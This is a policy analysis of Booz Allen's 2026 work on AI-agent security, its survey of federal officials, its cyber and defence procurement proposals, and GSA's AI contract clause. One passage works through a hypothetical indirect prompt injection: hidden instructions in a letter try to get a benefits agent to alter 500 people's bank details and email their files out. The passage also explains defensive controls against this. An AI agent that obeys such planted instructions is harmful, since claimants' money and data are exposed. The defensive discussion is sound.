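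Federal demand for AI was rising before the Action Plan. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, says agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Brookings later found some alignment between federal AI contracts and the plan, but the plan can't explain all of the growth.

In May 2025, two months before the plan, Rozanski said he expected the government to use more fixed-price and outcome-based contracts. But the share of Booz Allen's revenue from fixed-price work fell slightly in fiscal 2026. The plan's recommendations on government and defence adoption don't mention outcome-based contracts, although commenters had asked OSTP for them. Booz Allen discussed outcome-based contracts in its May 2026 policy papers.

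## AI agents, cyber policy and defence purchasing in 2026

In March 2026, Booz Allen sent comments to NIST on the security of AI agents. In May it published two policy papers two days apart, one on cyber policy and the other on how the Defence Department buys technology.

### The filing on AI agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for the comments in January, and the Federal Register (2026) notice set a deadline of March 9. NIST (2026) said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines. An agent can send an email, change a record or run a program, so an attacker who misleads it can do more damage than one who misleads a chatbot.

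The request covered threats, security practices, assessment methods, limits on the systems where agents run, and broader policy and research questions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviews more than 80 substantive replies. It lists Booz Allen as answering questions on every subject except policy and research.

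Wallsten and Oh Lam name Booz Allen among the companies that recommended *least privilege*, *isolation* and *runtime governance*. They describe this set of controls as the one most commonly recommended, so its inclusion in NIST's eventual guidelines would be weak evidence of Booz Allen's influence. Their summary doesn't show how the company wanted agencies to apply the controls or whether it wanted any of them to be compulsory.

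A hypothetical benefits office shows how the controls work. It uses an agent to read claimants' letters and update their addresses. An attacker uploads a letter containing hidden instructions to change the bank details of 500 other people and email their files to an outside address. This is *indirect prompt injection*, the threat that most worried the commenters. Some cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90% of the time, so the office shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

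Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for its task. While handling this letter, the agent can open one claimant's record and propose a new address, but it cannot open the other 500 records or edit anyone's bank details, even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instructions.

Isolation means running the agent in a closed computing environment. The office connects that environment to the claims database but not to an outside mail server, so the agent cannot send the files out.

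Runtime governance means checking the agent's actions while it works. Separate software logs each request, detects that the agent has requested 500 records while handling one letter, and stops the agent. An official approves each address change before it takes effect.

Three Booz Allen staff members, Lebert, Nguyen and Sanghvi (2026), describe similar measures in *How Can You Trust Agentic AI?*, published in the company's magazine, *Velocity*. They recommend a "composite identity" that combines the permissions of the agent with those of the person using it, so junior employees can't use the agent to open files they couldn't open themselves. They also suggest having a second agent, ideally running on a different model, repeat sensitive operations and flag any disagreement.

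These controls limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make it accurate. The agent could still misread a genuine letter and propose the wrong address, and a busy official could approve it. Human approval also uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture NIST's guidelines, because the commenters sell many parts of an agent system. But they warn that voluntary NIST standards often become compulsory in practice, through purchasing rules, insurance or negligence lawsuits. Compulsory standards could bring more work to Booz Allen.

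### The survey of federal officials

Booz Allen also has some evidence on how ready agencies are, from an online survey it worked on with the research firm Market Connections in April 2026. The 14-question survey was for federal officials who make or influence decisions about IT and cybersecurity. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey* gives the number of respondents as 105.

In Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026), 7% of respondents said their agency regularly used AI agents, and another 51% said it was testing them. Only 28% were extremely or very confident that their agency could deploy agents securely. Half were moderately confident, and the rest were slightly confident or not confident at all.

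ExecutiveBiz concluded that agencies were deploying agents faster than they could secure them. That conclusion is a bit strong, because most of the reported deployments were trials, and moderate confidence is reasonable for someone running a trial.

It is more worrying that 22% of respondents told Booz Allen their agency had not settled who was primarily accountable if an agent caused a security incident or failure. Others named the programme owner (26%), the IT organisation (22%), an AI governance office (21%) or a cybersecurity or risk office (10%). The company treated this spread as further evidence of a lack of consensus, but different agencies can sensibly give the job to different offices.

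That 22% is about 23 people. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, and Booz Allen doesn't explain how it chose the respondents. Several may work for the same agency, so the results can't show what share of agencies has the problem.

Booz Allen, the survey's sponsor, also sells solutions to the problems it asked about. When asked to pick two things that would make them more confident about expanding their use of agents, 56% of respondents chose better monitoring tools, which Booz Allen can supply. Only 20% chose third-party security certification, although an independent check would be good protection against a contractor's exaggerated claims.

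### Four reforms in cyber policy

Brad Medairy, who leads Booz Allen's national cyber business, wrote the company's May 6 paper, *America's Cyber Strategy Into Action*. He argued that AI has cut the time needed for a cyber operation from weeks to minutes, while most laws and policies still assume that a person will decide how to respond over hours or days. He proposed four reforms.

1. The government should rely on private companies to develop cyber capabilities and expand them quickly.
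2. Congress and the administration should write rules for imposing costs on attackers. The rules would cover how to identify an attacker, what response is proportionate and who can approve it when time is short.
3. Agencies should defend their networks at the speed of AI, make wider use of zero trust, and secure the AI in their most important systems. *Zero trust* is a security design that checks every request for access and limits how far an intruder can move.
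4. Agencies should buy cyber technology faster, with more use of Other Transaction Authority and outcome-based contracts, which tie payment to measured results.

Medairy wanted industry to become an "extension of national cyber capability", with a lasting role in operations. He did not say whether contractors would take part in attacks on foreign networks, or who would be responsible for an attack on the wrong network. Both questions are very important if decisions take seconds.

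Medairy's proposal on securing AI is the most relevant to agents. He wanted policy to require that models and agents supporting mission-critical operations follow zero trust principles and be "rigorously tested prior to deployment". Such a requirement would go further than the voluntary guidelines NIST is preparing. But he didn't define a mission-critical operation or say who should do the testing and what an agent must do to pass.

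The request for more use of Other Transaction Authority seems at odds with Booz Allen's warning to investors about new competition, but the company might still benefit. In *The Business of Military AI*, a March report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that most of the money spent under this authority had gone to the largest defence contractors. Congress created the authority to attract "nontraditional" suppliers, but the legal definition of that term is so broad that big companies often qualify.

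Medairy is right that ordinary purchasing is slow. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the usual rules could take two years. But GAO warned that agreements outside those rules can reduce accountability and transparency.

The Army's purchase of augmented reality headsets went badly. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army used Other Transaction Authority for an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion. In 2022, the Defence Department's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and a congressman reported that most soldiers had suffered at least one physical impairment from it.

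Outcome-based contracts need clear measures too. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, told GAO that the department had first funded the programme without well-defined requirements in order to move quickly. They later found they couldn't hold suppliers to weekly deliverables. Medairy wanted agencies to specify results rather than technical details. That may well produce better systems, but someone still has to define the results precisely enough to decide whether the supplier should be paid.

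### Three steps for defence purchasing

The second paper, published on May 8, is *How America Can Modernize Government Acquisition and Close the Defense Technology Gap*, by Steve Escaravage, who leads Booz Allen's defence technology group, and Frank Cristinzio, its director of government relations. They proposed a wider definition of commercial products, a move away from cost contracts, and fewer accounting and audit rules.

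Suppose the Army wants to use a language model already sold to the public to summarise maintenance reports on a classified network. It would also need a contractor to secure the model, connect it to military data and adapt it to the task.

Escaravage and Cristinzio wanted Congress to extend the definition of a commercial product to cover modifications needed for military use. The Army could then buy the adapted system as a commercial product, through faster procedures. It would also lose the right to demand certified data on the contractor's costs, which it can otherwise require for large contracts without enough price competition. Booz Allen would benefit because it sells this kind of adaptation, which it calls "last mile engineering".

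Good evidence supports the idea that adaptation matters. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems GAO reviewed said performance depended more on the quality of a supplier's services than on the model's algorithms. But the Army can't determine from this what those services should cost.

Toh and Ayoub mainly object that the commercial exemption relies on competition for ordinary customers to keep prices down, when a feature that handles classified information may have no ordinary customers. They report that Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after officials classified it as commercial. Congress has already widened the definition of a commercial product to cover products "of a type" that the public uses, and Booz Allen's proposal would widen it further.

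Booz Allen's second proposal was to make fixed-price contracts the default and move existing cost contracts to newer forms, for example when an agency decides whether to extend one. Under a fixed-price contract, the Army might agree to pay $20 million for a finished system. Booz Allen would bear the risk of an overrun in return for the higher margins it expects, and would avoid many of the audits that come with cost contracts.

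Fixed-price contracts work best when the buyer knows what it wants. Officials at all five agencies GAO studied had trouble defining requirements for AI and understanding its price. A fixed price can also be too high. The Army rejected proposals that included AI licences at around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Escaravage and Cristinzio partly addressed the uncertainty by suggesting outcome-based contracts where requirements change and cost contracts for some research and early development.

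Booz Allen wanted the defence department to cut overlapping audits and accounting rules for the remaining cost contracts. It complained that defence rules on business systems ran to more than 1,200 pages, and argued that the cost of preventing another "$500 hammer" had itself raised the hammer's price to $500. With these cuts, Booz Allen would spend less on records and audits if the Army bought its system under a cost contract. Smaller companies that can't easily afford specialist accountants might also spend less.

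Escaravage and Cristinzio gave no estimate of what the rules cost or how much overcharging they prevent, but they asked the department to find out, which is the right place to start. Toh and Ayoub argue that the law on certified cost data mainly requires information companies already keep, and lets them bill the government for compliance costs. That law is only part of what Booz Allen complained about, so their argument doesn't show whether the other rules are worth keeping.

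Booz Allen was open about its financial interest, calling the shift to commercial technology "good business". It has committed $300 million to its own venture fund and $400 million to a fund run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could gain from faster military purchases as an investor as well as a contractor.

### Testing the technology and auditing the supplier

Booz Allen thus asked the government to require more testing of AI and to do less auditing of the companies that supply it. A government could reasonably do both, because technical tests and financial audits check different things. A test can show whether an agent does its job and withstands an attack, while an audit can show whether the supplier charged properly for it.

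But this separation does not hold in an outcome-based contract, where the test result also determines the payment. A contractor that measures its own results has an incentive to overstate them. Neither paper specifies who should measure the results.

Booz Allen also did not explain where the testers would come from. NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet. According to Toh and Ayoub, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons systems and ended its contractor support, although it is responsible for 268 systems. In 2023, Rozanski had asked Congress to fund the department's testing offices. Neither May paper repeated that request, though doing so would have made Medairy's proposal much more practical.

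Faster purchasing can also limit testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy an AI planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. Its officials told GAO that, as a result, they couldn't require the supplier to run tests after the award.

Medairy's paper has a similar tension, because it calls for testing before deployment but also praises Other Transaction Authority for letting agencies test products in "live or semi-live environments". The two positions are compatible, since a small trial with real users can come before full deployment. But this requires a clear line between a trial and regular use, which was also missing from the governance process Booz Allen described in 2021.

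Testing before deployment isn't enough, because a model's performance can decline as the model or its data changes. Officials at several agencies told GAO that they needed to keep testing systems after deploying them. Booz Allen's own engineers, Lebert and colleagues, recommend monitoring an agent throughout its life, but Medairy's proposed testing requirement covers only the period before deployment.

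GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases in depth and found that none of the four agencies responsible systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs, for instance, abandoned a suicide prevention tool without documenting the lessons, even though it was buying other AI for the same purpose. GAO recommended that the agencies change their policies so that these lessons are recorded, and all four agreed. The recommendation was more modest than anything in Booz Allen's papers. Better records would help officials write requirements and recognise a bad price, whatever kind of contract they used.

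### The GSA contract clause and the OpenAI partnership

While Booz Allen was publishing its proposals, GSA was writing a contract clause on large language models that could affect the company more directly. GSA issued a draft in March 2026 and a revised version in June, with comments due by August 3. It said in the Federal Register that it wanted feedback before taking further action.

*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version that GSA later issued.

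| | March draft | June draft | Issued version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases of AI by the government, but generally not a contractor's internal use |
| Political bias | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | The principles, without that example | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
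| Other suppliers | Prime contractor responsible for any AI service provider | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties passed down only to subcontractors that handle government data |

One of the four roles in the June draft was "LLM System Integrator", a company that selects, configures and adapts a model for a particular use. Much of Booz Allen's work closely matches this description, so the company had good reason to comment, but no comment from it is known.

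*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, a data analytics company that also supplies other developers' models, objected to being responsible for systems it didn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed some of the revisions but wanted a clearer scope and more time to comply (PSC, 2026). These comments are not evidence of Booz Allen's position, though it might share some of the concerns.

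Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which information about the government's use of AI needs protection. GSA later added a definition that uses nearly the same criteria, as Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’*. This match is closer than any between Booz Allen's comments and NIST's framework, so Tillipman's influence is easier to see.

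The clause took effect on October 19 as a deviation from GSA's normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. It gives the government the right to run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend the model's use at any time. This supports some of the testing Medairy wanted, but the clause only permits testing and does not require it before deployment.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about material changes that make a model more biased, less safe or less reliable. This could be difficult for a company that adapts other developers' models, since it may not know what they have changed. Booz Allen's June partnership with OpenAI could help. According to Lyons-Burt, it gives Booz Allen's engineers more information about OpenAI's planned products, along with technical resources and specialised training.

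The partnership also gives Booz Allen a reason to favour OpenAI's models when it advises agencies on which models to buy. The deal is not unusual, since rival contractor Accenture announced its own collaboration with OpenAI in May. Lebert and colleagues recommend building systems so that agencies can easily replace one model with another, which would limit the harm from biased advice. But if an agency hired Booz Allen to test an agent built on an OpenAI model, the company would be judging its partner's product, so the agency would have good reason to use its right to run its own tests.
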